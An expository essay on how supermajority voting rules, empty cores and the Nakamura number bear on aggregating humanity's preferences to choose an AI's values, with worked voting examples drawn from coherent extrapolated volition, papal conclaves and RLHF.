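# Supermajority Voting and Empty Cores in Choosing Values for AI

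## Voting on what an AI should bring about

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. People hold different values, so whoever builds a very capable system also has to decide whose values it will serve. Some proposals would find out what humanity as a whole wants by combining everyone's preferences, then have the AI pursue the result. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began the field in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Legislatures often require more than a bare majority for decisions that are hard to undo, and few decisions would be harder to undo than the choice of goals for a very powerful AI.

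### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known of these proposals is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the goal for a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human intelligence. By "volition" he meant what a person would want with better information. If Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond that is actually in box B, his volition is for box B. CEV extends this correction to everyone alive. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. It would act on those wishes only where they cohere.

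Yudkowsky argued for counting everyone because programmers are ordinary people with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. Any list of principles they drew up would also fix their own moral errors in place. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example of ancient Greeks, who would have programmed an AI to promote glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky also hoped that counting everyone would leave rival groups with less to fight over. A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that it would, because equal weights for all living people would sharply cut the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

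Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are clear and predictable and meet no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need little consensus to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures, but a great deal to steer humanity into one. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to become raw material for a paperclip factory, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent that fate and leave the choice of toppings alone. If humanity's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

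He began to doubt the consensus rules while he was still writing the essay. He noticed that if replacing the programmers' first design required near-unanimity, that design might stay in force only because nobody could gather enough votes to replace it. He made the rules optional features of a later society instead. He also worried about large majorities, because 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He called this "a real possibility" and saw no safe way to rule it out in advance.

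Other writers doubt that the wishes would cohere. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that a shared human core underlies the moralities of different cultures. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint, and plans instead for many actors with many goals. Observation cannot settle this dispute, because nobody has extrapolated anyone's volition. It is easier to study how far people agree now, which surveys can measure, and how much agreement a given voting rule needs to yield an answer, which is a mathematical question.

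### What the designers still have to decide

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) called the view that an AI should follow the aggregate ethical views of society "social choice ethics". He thought its foundations weak. Some people hold the view out of fairness, because those whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Others would rather not wrestle with ethics themselves. A third argument is that crowds are wise, but calling one view wiser than another requires a standard of better and worse, and taking that standard from the crowd would be circular. Baum's main objection, which applies to the first two reasons, is that society has many possible aggregate views, depending on how one does the aggregating. The designers must therefore make three decisions before the AI can begin.

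One difficulty is standing, or whose views count. About a quarter of living people are under fifteen. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone now alive, and if AI systems had votes, somebody could win any election by making copies of them. Another difficulty is measurement. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones, in which the discount rates ran from minus 6 per cent to infinity. An AI that used the lowest rate would give the future somewhat more weight than the present, and one that used the highest would give it none. Extrapolating from people's current views to what they would think after reflection does not remove the difficulty, because somebody must choose how to extrapolate, and careful reflection sometimes leads people to conclusions most others find appalling. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar,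 who reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong.

The last decision is aggregation, or how to turn many views into one. Baum argued that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because each of the three decisions concerns how the AI would do the figuring. Yudkowsky had conceded this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Baum concluded that these choices can matter more than whether an AI uses social choice at all. He is persuasive on standing and measurement, and no theorem about voting will help with either. But aggregation can still go wrong once it is clear who votes and what each voter prefers, and voting theory explains a good deal about how.

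### Rankings, quotas and cycles

Baum remarked that the literature on CEV had barely touched social choice theory. In the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued for applying it to present-day language models. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Conitzer and colleagues thought developers were making ad hoc choices about whom to ask, what criteria to use and how to combine the judgments. They argued that a principled method would be fairer, more accurate on matters of fact and more widely accepted. They also warned that naive ways of combining preferences can produce collective preferences that form a cycle.

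An alternative is an option in a vote, and a ranking is one voter's ordering of the alternatives from best to worst. A profile lists every voter's ranking. The number of possible profiles grows quickly. If ties are allowed, one voter can rank three alternatives in 13 ways, so three voters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. In this section, *n* is the number of voters and *m* is the number of alternatives.

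In a pairwise vote, each voter backs whichever of two alternatives they rank higher. The quota, *q*, is the number or share of voters who must prefer one alternative to another for the first to beat the second. Simple majority rule requires more than half of the voters, and a supermajority rule sets a higher quota. A coalition is any group of voters, and a winning coalition is one large enough to meet the quota. With 100 voters and a quota of 67, any 67 people form a winning coalition, and any 34 who prefer *y* to *x* can stop *x* from beating *y*.

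Suppose there are three voters and three possible futures. Humanity puts its wealth into settling space in A, into long and comfortable lives on Earth in B, and into restoring wilderness in C.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Each voter's ranking is perfectly sensible. The pairwise votes go as follows.

| Vote | For the winner | Against | Result |
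|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Voters 1 and 3 | Voter 2 | A beats B |
| B against C | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | B beats C |
| C against A | Voters 2 and 3 | Voter 1 | C beats A |

This is a cycle, a ring of alternatives in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Condorcet described it in 1785. Whichever future the AI brought about, two out of three voters would have preferred the same alternative. Voting in rounds hides this problem without solving it, because whoever sets the order of the votes picks the future. If voters choose between A and B first, and then between the winner and C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with C and A, B wins.

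Respectable voting methods can pick different winners from the same ballots, so a cleverer way of counting does not settle which alternative should win. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, of whom 4 rank the alternatives ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. These preferences also form a cycle: A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. A Borda count, which gives two points for every first place and one for every second, elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle by ignoring its narrowest victory, elects B.

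Arrow's theorem explains why no method avoids every difficulty of this sort. Arrow proved that when there are more than two alternatives, no rule can meet four conditions at once: it produces a collective ranking from every possible profile, it follows every unanimous preference, it ranks any two alternatives only by how voters rank those two, and it lets no single voter dictate the result. Any method of combining rankings therefore violates at least one of them, and choosing a method partly means choosing which condition to give up.

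The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that pairwise majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement of a collective ranking. The same is true of pairwise voting with a quota higher than a simple majority.

Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly people feel, which CEV would include. Strength of feeling can break a cycle. If voters 1 and 2 in the table barely prefer B to C, while voter 3 cares intensely about C, then C looks like the better choice. But the AI would then need a common scale for different people's feelings, and Arrow thought such a scale was meaningless. Baum adds the case of people with sacred values, which they refuse to trade against anything. Two such people on opposite sides would count as having infinitely strong preferences against each other. A supermajority quota needs only a count of who prefers what, and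 it is a rough substitute for the broad agreement that Yudkowsky wanted.

### World-states, texts and responses

Conitzer and colleagues found it harder to say what people would be voting on for an AI than for an election. In principle, a ballot could list every possible setting of a model's internal parameters, but no voter could make sense of it. Three other kinds of alternatives are more promising.

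The most ambitious thing to vote on is a whole state of the world, like the three futures above. CEV is ultimately about such states. A vote could also be about a text that lays down an AI's values. One such text is *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a long document that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, except for some specialised ones. Even here there can be many alternatives. If voters can accept or reject each of ten clauses, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible texts.

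People could instead vote on single responses, and in a sense they already do. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that when the people who compare responses disagree, training a model on their comparisons amounts to aggregating their preferences, even if nobody intended to hold a vote. In an idealised case, the usual method ranks responses as a Borda count would.

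The theorems hold for all three because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes, a theorem holds whatever its terms stand for. Even the voters need not be people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that ethical principles could act as the voters and rank an AI's responses.

Knowing that most people approve of a text is not enough to predict which responses they would get from an AI, or which they would like. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports an experiment in which different language models applied the same written principles to pairs of responses. When two models agreed that a principle was relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 72 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. People might agree more or less often, but the wording clearly left much of the decision to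 the reader. People's approval of the text may also be shallow. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and proposes testing whether those who endorse a principle still support it when it conflicts with something else they want.

The step from texts to world-states is just as uncertain. People can back the same procedure because each expects it to prove them right. Arbital counts this as a strength of CEV, giving the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on the experiment that would settle it. It also acknowledges that such agreement is easier to reach before the result is known. In an example from social choice theory, two men both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off because each overrates his chances.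 Their unanimity would disappear if they knew who would win. A large vote for a set of AI values could resemble either the scientists' agreement or the duelists'.

The quota matters whichever of these objects people vote on. In the three-voter cycle, two-thirds of the voters back the winner of each pairwise vote, so under a two-thirds quota every future still loses to another. If the quota is all three votes, no future loses, but none wins either. With billions of voters and far more than three alternatives, is there a quota at which some outcome could avoid losing to any other, and could any outcome beat all the others?

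## Three things a supermajority mandate can mean

A mandate is the authority that a collective decision gives to an AI, or to its builders, to pursue stated goals. Someone who claims a two-thirds mandate for an outcome could mean that there is no rival that two-thirds of voters prefer to it. They could also mean that two-thirds prefer it to each rival in turn, or only that two-thirds prefer it to the status quo. For the same set of votes, one of these claims can be true and another false.

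The three futures in the earlier cycle were settling space (A), comfortable lives on Earth (B) and restoring wilderness (C). This example adds the status quo (S), in which nobody gives an AI any such goal. A hundred voters rank the four alternatives like this.

| Voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C | S |
| 30 | B | C | A | S |
| 30 | C | A | B | S |
| 10 | S | A | B | C |

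Ninety of these voters form thirty copies of the earlier three-voter cycle, and the other ten prefer the status quo. The next table shows how many voters prefer each row's alternative to each column's. Kondratev and Nesterov (2019) call this kind of table a tournament matrix in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*.

| | over A | over B | over C | over S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
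| A | – | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| B | 30 | – | 70 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 30 | – | 90 |
| S | 10 | 10 | 10 | – |

Plan A beats plan B by 70 votes to 30, B beats plan C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each plan beats the status quo by 90 to 10.

### Unbeaten, winning and approved

An alternative *x* is in the core at quota *q* if, for every other alternative *y*, fewer than *q* voters prefer *y* to *x*. The largest number in A's column is 60, so A is in the core at any quota above 60. An alternative can be in the core even if nobody likes it much, as long as no group large enough to pass a replacement agrees on one. The core can contain several alternatives or none.

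An alternative *x* is a supermajority winner at quota *q* if, for every other alternative *y*, at least *q* voters prefer *x* to *y*. At simple majority, this is usually called a Condorcet winner. This time the test uses A's row, where the smallest number is 40, against C. Two alternatives can't both be winners, because each would need more than half of the voters to prefer it to the other.

An alternative has baseline approval at quota *q* if at least *q* voters prefer it to one fixed fallback. With S as the fallback, A, B and C each have 90 per cent approval. Many real supermajority rules work this way. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) treats an option as attainable only if it has the required majority over the status quo, and says such requirements are meant to protect the status quo from accidental majorities and keep it from cycling.

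A supermajority winner beats every other alternative, including the fallback, so it always has baseline approval (unless it is the fallback itself) and is always the only alternative in the core. But an alternative can have baseline approval and be alone in the core without being a supermajority winner. At a quota of 67, A is the only alternative in the core and has 90 per cent approval over the status quo, yet 60 of the 100 voters prefer C to A.

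Approval also depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback were C instead of S, B would get 70 votes and still have approval at a quota of 67, but A would get only 40. A bad enough fallback makes approval easy to get. Nearly any plan would win a vote against Arbital's paperclip factory, and the size of that vote would mainly reflect how much people dislike the factory.

*The q-Condorcet efficiency of positional rules* (Courtin, Martin and Moyouwou, 2013) uses "q-Condorcet winner" for any candidate who never loses at quota *q*. Such a candidate is in the core but need not beat anybody. The term can therefore mislead readers into thinking that supermajority winners are much easier to find than they are.

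When voters rank the alternatives without ties, one number determines both whether an alternative *x* is in the core and whether it is a supermajority winner. Let *w* be the largest number of the *n* voters who prefer any single rival to *x*. The other *n* − *w* voters prefer *x* to that rival. With a quota of *q*, *x* is therefore in the core when *w* is below *q*, and is a supermajority winner when *w* is no more than *n* − *q*. For example, with 100 voters and a quota of 67, *x* is in the core if *w* is 66 or less, but is a supermajority winner only if *w* is 33 or less. If *w* is between 34 and 66, *x* is unbeaten but is not a winner.

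This gap almost disappears under simple majority. With 101 voters and a quota of 51, both tests require a worst defeat of 50 or less, so any unbeaten alternative also beats all the others. People used to majority voting can therefore treat "nothing beats it" and "it beats everything" as the same claim, but the two differ greatly under a two-thirds rule.

### What a higher quota does

Raising the quota can only enlarge the core. If fewer than 67 voters prefer any given rival to *x*, then fewer than 71 do, so an alternative in the core at 67 is still there at 71. The set of supermajority winners can only shrink, because an alternative with at least 71 voters on its side against every rival also has at least 67. The set of alternatives with baseline approval can only shrink for the same reason. The argument works for any two quotas and any set of rankings. In *Electing the pope*, Ponsatí and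 Zápal (2026) prove it for the core and for baseline approval, calling the candidates "stable" and "electable" respectively.

In the 100-voter example the changes come at 61, 71 and 91 votes.

| Quota | Core | Supermajority winner | Baseline approval over S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 60 | Empty | None | A, B, C |
| 61 to 70 | A | None | A, B, C |
| 71 to 90 | A, B, C | None | A, B, C |
| 91 to 100 | A, B, C, S | None | None |

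A enters the core at a threshold of 61 because C's majority over A is then too small to replace it. Voters' preferences haven't changed, and a simple majority would still replace A with C. B and C enter at 71 for the same reason. At 91, even the status quo is unbeaten, although nine in ten voters prefer each of the three plans to it.

Raising the quota can also remove a Condorcet winner, which this example can't show because it has none. Kondratev and Nesterov give another profile of 100 voters in which *a* beats *b* by 51 to 49 and beats both *c* and *d* by 57 to 43. At a quota of 51, *a* is the Condorcet winner and the only candidate in the core. At 52, *a* is no longer the winner, because its majority over *b* is one vote too small, and *b* joins it in the core. At 58, *c* joins them. The fourth candidate, *d*, is not in the core at any quota, because all 100 voters prefer *c* to it.

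The case of *d* illustrates unanimity, where the quota is *n*. An alternative then loses only if every voter prefers the same rival, so the core consists of all the outcomes that no other outcome improves on for everyone, which economists call Pareto-efficient. These include any outcome that even one voter ranks first, so S's ten supporters in the main example are more than enough to put it in the core. By contrast, every voter must prefer a unanimous winner to every rival, so one exists only if everyone has the same first choice. On a question as large as the future of humanity, a unanimity rule would probably leave a huge number of outcomes unbeaten and produce no winner.

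### The min-max majority

Rosenthal (1975), in *Voting Majority Sizes*, posed the general problem of finding the smallest majority at which at least one option is undefeated, so the core is not empty, given known restrictions on what voters might want. For a single profile, the answer follows from each option's worst defeat, which is 60 for A, 70 for B and C, and 90 for S. The smallest of these, 60, is the min-max majority. The core is empty at every quota up to and including the min-max majority, and non-empty at every quota above it.

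Simpson in 1969 and Kramer in 1977 independently suggested electing the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest, as Darlington (2018) notes in arguing for this method. In the example, A would win. Bubboloni and Gori (2018) proved in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence* that the method always picks exactly the alternatives in the core at the lowest majority quota where the core is not empty. The method therefore gives the same result as starting at a simple majority and raising the quota one vote at a time until the core is no longer empty.

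There is a reasonable case for stopping there. In a cycle, every choice overrules some majority, and *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2013) argues that smaller majorities should yield to larger ones. Choosing A overrules the 60 voters who prefer C, choosing B overrules the 70 who prefer A, and choosing C overrules the 70 who prefer B. Nehring and Pivato add that the argument treats all the comparisons as equally important. If the choice between space and wilderness mattered much more than the others, overruling 60 voters on it might be worse than overruling 70 on another.

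A small worst defeat can also mean that an alternative's opponents disagree with one another. Suppose 51 of 100 voters rank some outcome D last, 49 rank it first, and the voters' rankings of three other outcomes form a cycle with majorities of about two-thirds. D's worst defeat is 51, while each of the others has a worst defeat of about 66. At a quota of 60, D is the only outcome in the core, even though a majority ranks it last. Bubboloni and Gori describe a related oddity. Unless there are very few voters or alternatives, for some profiles the Simpson–Kramer method picks a single outcome and would pick the same one if every voter's ranking were reversed.

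The min-max majority is specific to one profile, and nobody knows humanity's profile in advance. A rule-maker who wants a guarantee has to choose a quota high enough for every possible profile. How high depends on the number of alternatives, through a quantity called the Nakamura number.

### Instability and indecision

If the quota is too low given how much the voters disagree, every policy loses to some other policy. Okada and Sawa (2016), in *An evolutionary approach to social choice problems with q-quota rules*, model voting as a process that never ends. In each period, a challenger is drawn at random from all the policies and replaces the current policy if at least *q* voters prefer the challenger.

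In the 100-voter example, a quota of 51 lets any of the three plans replace the status quo, S. The process then cycles forever, because C can replace A, B can replace C, and A can replace B. With a quota of 67, B can still replace C and A can still replace B, but C's 60 votes are no longer enough to replace A, so the process always ends at A, wherever it started. With a quota of 71, whichever plan comes up first replaces S and then stays. With a quota of 91, S stays.

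An empty core therefore means instability, at least where people can vote again. A choice of goals for a very powerful AI might be irreversible, in which case policy would not cycle. But a group large enough to pass a replacement would still want one, and would fail to get it only because the decision could not be reversed.

In *The Generic Existence of a Core for q-Rules*, Saari recounts that when a simple majority of cardinals could elect a pope, the Catholic Church several times split between a pope and a rival antipope. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council raised the requirement to two-thirds. A pope elected under this rule starts with at most a third of the cardinals against him. A challenger who also needs two-thirds must win over at least half of the pope's original supporters, which would require considerable mismanagement by the pope.

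The opposite failure is indecision, because a large core contains many unbeaten outcomes and the voting rule gives no reason to choose one over another. In the example at a quota of 71, all three plans would replace the status quo, so the outcome depends on which one somebody proposes first. Okada and Sawa's model offers a partial remedy, because its voters occasionally vote by mistake for the option they like less. At that quota, A needs only one mistaken vote to replace B, and B needs only one to replace C, but C needs eleven to replace A. As mistakes become rarer, the process spends nearly all its time at A. This result applies only in the very long run, however, and a community that votes once gets whichever plan was on the ballot.

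With an even higher quota, nothing can replace the status quo. Whether that is a success depends on whether the status quo deserves its advantage, though anyone who dislikes all three plans may count it as one. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, call the ordinary supermajority rule asymmetrical because a default option wins unless another option meets the quota. In the example, the default wins with ten supporters at a quota of 91. If it had to meet the same quota, it would fall 81 votes short. Yudkowsky's worry about near-unanimity concerned a default of this kind, the programmers' first design.

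Goodin and List's alternative is a symmetrical rule, under which every option has to meet the quota and the vote settles nothing if none does. They proved that no rule for choosing between two options can give a minority the power to block, treat both options alike, and always reach a verdict when one side has more votes. Simple majority gives a minority no power to block, the ordinary supermajority rule treats the options unequally, and the symmetrical rule sometimes reaches no verdict. If a question has to be settled, the symmetrical rule needs a further procedure for when no option meets the quota, so someone still has to decide what happens by default.

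Papal elections have also been slow to produce a winner. Ponsatí and Zápal count at least four conclaves in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that lasted more than 100 days. The U.S. Democratic Party also used a two-thirds rule for presidential nominations, and in 1924 it took 103 ballots to nominate John W. Davis. A lower quota would have made it easier to choose a winner, but also easier for the losers to unite behind someone else afterwards.

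A quota in the middle may not avoid both failures, and for some electorates it is the worst choice. Ponsatí and Zápal construct a case with five voters and three candidates. Three voters rank the candidates 1, 2, 3 and would accept any of them rather than go on voting forever. The fourth ranks them 2, 3, 1 and would accept only 2 and 3. The fifth ranks them 3, 1, 2 and would accept only 3. At a quota of four, no candidate is both unbeaten and acceptable to enough voters. Candidate 1 is the only one in the core, but only three voters would accept him. Enough voters would accept 2 or 3, but four voters prefer 1 to 2, and four prefer 2 to 3. At a quota of three, candidate 1 meets both conditions, and at a quota of five, candidate 3 does.

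Their result for the conclave is more encouraging. Suppose there are three serious candidates and every cardinal would accept exactly two of them rather than face endless deadlock. Then, unless the number of cardinals is a multiple of three, two-thirds rounded up is the only quota that guarantees a candidate who is both unbeaten and acceptable, whatever the cardinals' rankings. In 2005 that meant 77 votes out of 115. Ponsatí and Zápal think papal elections often have three serious candidates, and point out that newspapers named three likely winners at each of the last three conclaves. A vote on the future of humanity would have many more than three candidates.

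## How many alternatives a supermajority rule can handle

Whether a quota guarantees an unbeaten outcome depends on the number of alternatives. With two, any quota above one half is enough, since they cannot each have a majority over the other. With three, a simple majority can fail, as Condorcet's cycle shows. Higher quotas can guarantee an unbeaten outcome among more alternatives, and a theorem published by the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura in 1979 gives the exact limit.

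The theorem applies to simple games, which include quota rules. A simple game is a list of winning coalitions, the groups that can replace one alternative with another when all their members prefer the new one. Unlike quota rules, some simple games treat voters unequally. In the UN Security Council, a resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. A veto player is a voter who belongs to every winning coalition. The Security Council has five, if an abstention counts as consent. A quota rule has none unless it requires unanimity, which makes every voter a veto player.

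The Nakamura number of a simple game is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) gives the example of five voters and a quota of three. Any two winning coalitions overlap, because three plus three is more than five. But the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5} have no common member, so the Nakamura number is 3. The number is 2 if two separate groups can both win, so that each can keep undoing what the other has done. If there is a veto player, every winning coalition includes that player, and the number is infinite by convention.

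### Nakamura's theorem

With finitely many alternatives, the core is non-empty for every profile exactly when the number of alternatives is smaller than the Nakamura number. *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) gives a short proof, and *Computability of simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2007) gives another based on the same idea.

Suppose that the core is empty, so every alternative loses to some other. If we start at any alternative and keep moving to one that beats it, we must eventually return to an alternative we have already visited, because the ballot has only *m* alternatives. This gives a cycle of at most *m* alternatives. At each step of the cycle, all the members of some winning coalition prefer the new alternative to the old one. If *m* is smaller than the Nakamura number, these coalitions have at least one member in common.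 That voter would have to prefer each alternative in the cycle to the one before it, which is impossible for anyone with a ranking. So the core cannot be empty when *m* is smaller than the Nakamura number.

If there are at least as many alternatives as the Nakamura number, voters can have rankings that leave the core empty. To show this, we choose that many winning coalitions with no member common to all of them, and arrange the same number of alternatives in a ring. Each coalition is assigned one link of the ring, where its members must prefer the first alternative to the next. Every voter is missing from at least one coalition, so every voter can have a ranking that follows the ring everywhere except at that coalition's link. Every alternative in the ring then loses to the one before it. Any leftover alternatives go at the bottom of every ranking, where they lose to everything in the ring.

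Suppose that, of the five voters above, {1, 2, 3} back A over B, {3, 4, 5} back B over C, and {1, 2, 4, 5} back C over A. Voters 1 and 2 do not back B over C, so they can rank the alternatives CAB. Voter 3 does not back C over A and can rank them ABC. Voters 4 and 5 do not back A over B and can rank them BCA. A then beats B by 3 votes to 2, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 1.

The ballot has to be finite because, on an infinite one, there may always be a better alternative. If everyone prefers a longer-lasting civilisation to a shorter one, and there is no limit on how long one could last, every alternative loses unanimously to one that lasts longer.

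### The number for a quota rule

Under a quota rule, a winning coalition can leave out at most *n* − *q* voters. If *k* winning coalitions have no common member, each of the *n* voters is missing from at least one of them, so *k* × (*n* − *q*) must be at least *n*. Conversely, if *k* × (*n* − *q*) is at least *n*, the voters can be divided into *k* groups of at most *n* − *q*, and the *k* coalitions that each leave out one group all win and have no common member. The Nakamura number is therefore *n*/(*n* − *q*), rounded up to a whole number. Freixas and Kurz credit this formula to Ferejohn and Grether in 1974 and Peleg in 1978.

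The results for 100 voters are as follows.

| Quota | *n*/(*n* − *q*) | Nakamura number | Longest ballot with a guaranteed core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2.04 | 3 | 2 |
| 67 | 3.03 | 4 | 3 |
| 75 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 | – | Infinite | Any finite length |

Raising the quota makes room for the most additional alternatives when the quota is already near unanimity. With 100 voters, raising it from 51 votes to 75 makes room for one more alternative, while raising it from 90 to 99 makes room for ninety more. By the same formula, a ballot of *m* alternatives needs a quota above 1 − 1/*m* of the voters, which means more than half for two alternatives, two-thirds for three, and three-quarters for four.

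It matters whether the quota is exactly two-thirds or more than two-thirds. In 2005, a pope needed 77 of 115 votes, slightly more than two-thirds, so the Nakamura number was 4 and three candidates could not each lose to another. With 114 cardinals and a quota of 76, exactly two-thirds, the Nakamura number would have been 3, and three candidates could each have lost to another. The same can happen with four alternatives at a quota of exactly three-quarters, for example when 100 voters fall into four equal groups.

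| Voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | a | b | c | d |
| 25 | b | c | d | a |
| 25 | c | d | a | b |
| 25 | d | a | b | c |

Only the second group prefers *b* to *a*, so *a* beats *b* by 75 votes to 25. Likewise, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *d* beats *a*, all by 75 to 25, while *a* ties with *c* and *b* ties with *d*. At a quota of 75, every alternative loses to another, so the core is empty. At 76, none loses, so all four are in the core. MacIver (2017) points out in a blog post that this rotation works with any number of alternatives. With *N* alternatives, each majority in the cycle is 1 − 1/*N*, so no single quota short of unanimity rules out cycles for every *N*.

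### Thirty-three yes-or-no questions

A ballot of future worlds would be very long. Suppose worlds differed only on a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether people settle other planets or parents may choose their children's genes. Each new question doubles the number of worlds. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. If all of them vote, guaranteeing a nonempty core requires the following quotas.

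| Questions | Possible worlds | Quota needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | More than 50% |
| 2 | 4 | More than 75% |
| 3 | 8 | More than 87.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | More than 99.9% |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | All but one person |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | Everyone |

A two-thirds rule can guarantee an unbeaten outcome for one yes-or-no question but not for two. The ten-clause text of AI values described earlier has 1,024 versions, so it needs a quota so high that about 8 million people could block a change. JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from a Japanese agricultural research centre, puts the world population at 8.3 billion. With 33 questions, there are about 8.6 billion combinations of answers, so only unanimity can guarantee an unbeaten outcome. The Census Bureau expects the population to peak at 10.6 billion in 2092, but a 34th question would raise the number of combinations above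 that.

A ballot with 8.6 billion entries would be impractical, so somebody would have to draw up a shortlist. If it had nine worlds on it, a quota just under 90 per cent would guarantee that one of them was unbeaten by the others. But nearly everyone might still prefer a world that had been left out, so whoever chose the shortlist would make much of the decision instead of the voters.

These quotas are for the worst possible profile, and they predict nothing about the one that humanity actually has.

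### The price of a veto

Unanimity prevents an empty core by giving everybody a veto. If a veto player has a favourite alternative, no winning coalition can form against it, so it is always in the core. But if that favourite is the status quo, one person can block a change that all 8.2 billion others would prefer.

Under a lower quota *q*, any group of *n* − *q* + 1 voters can block a change. The formula therefore means that a core is guaranteed on a ballot of *m* alternatives only if any group containing one *m*th of the voters can block every change. With four alternatives and 100 voters, any 25 people must be able to do so.

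Weighting votes by wealth, expertise or strength of feeling can raise the Nakamura number, but not by much unless somebody has a large share of the weight. Freixas and Kurz proved that for a given quota, expressed as a share of the total weight, the number is never lower than the equal-vote formula gives. At a quota of 76 per cent, equal votes in a large electorate give a Nakamura number of 5. If votes are unequal but nobody holds more than 1 per cent of the weight, the number is still 5. It becomes infinite only if some voter holds more than 24 per cent, which is enough for a veto.

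A more complicated rule would not escape vetoes either. Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, studied rules that treat all alternatives alike, never count extra support against an alternative, and never produce a cycle. They found that the veto characterises these rules when no voter is indifferent between alternatives. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, dropped the requirement that alternatives be treated alike. They kept Arrow's other conditions but required only a collective preference without cycles, instead of a full ranking. They proved that when alternatives outnumber voters, some individual must have a veto over at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions would produce more alternatives than there are people. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) obtains similar impossibility results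 for fewer alternatives than voters by considering vetoes held by groups.

So the choice is partly about how small a group should be able to stop everyone else. Giving a few million people a veto may be sensible if the fallback is tolerable and a mistake would be permanent. It is much harder to defend if the fallback is a catastrophe that nearly everyone wants to avoid, because those few million could then insist on almost any terms.

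### Rules that sometimes reach no verdict

A rule without a veto player can handle three or more alternatives only if it tolerates deadlock. Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, asked which simple games have a finite Nakamura number greater than three, which a rule without a veto player needs to guarantee a core for three alternatives. They found two main conditions besides the absence of a veto player: a coalition and its complement (everyone outside it) must never both win, and some coalition must lose along with its complement.

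A short argument shows why deadlock is needed. Suppose that whenever a coalition loses, everyone outside it wins. Consider two different winning coalitions, each of which would lose if any member left. The voters who belong to both form a losing coalition, because they leave out at least one member of each. Everyone outside this overlap therefore forms a third winning coalition. No voter belongs to all three coalitions, so the Nakamura number is at most 3. Simple majority rule with 101 voters is an example. It always settles a vote between two alternatives, but some combinations of voter preferences produce a cycle among three.

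Committees of four are an exception under majority rule. A majority of four is three, so the committee can split two against two and decide nothing. The formula gives a Nakamura number of 4, so three alternatives can never form a cycle in which each loses to another. Adding a fifth member removes the ties and makes such a cycle possible again.

Supermajority rules have far more room for deadlock. With 100 voters and a quota of 67, a group of 34 to 66 voters cannot win, and neither can the voters outside it. Kumabe and Mihara observe that such rules often leave the group unable to strictly rank some alternatives. In the four-group rotation, a quota of 76 leaves all six pairwise votes undecided, so all four alternatives are in the core.

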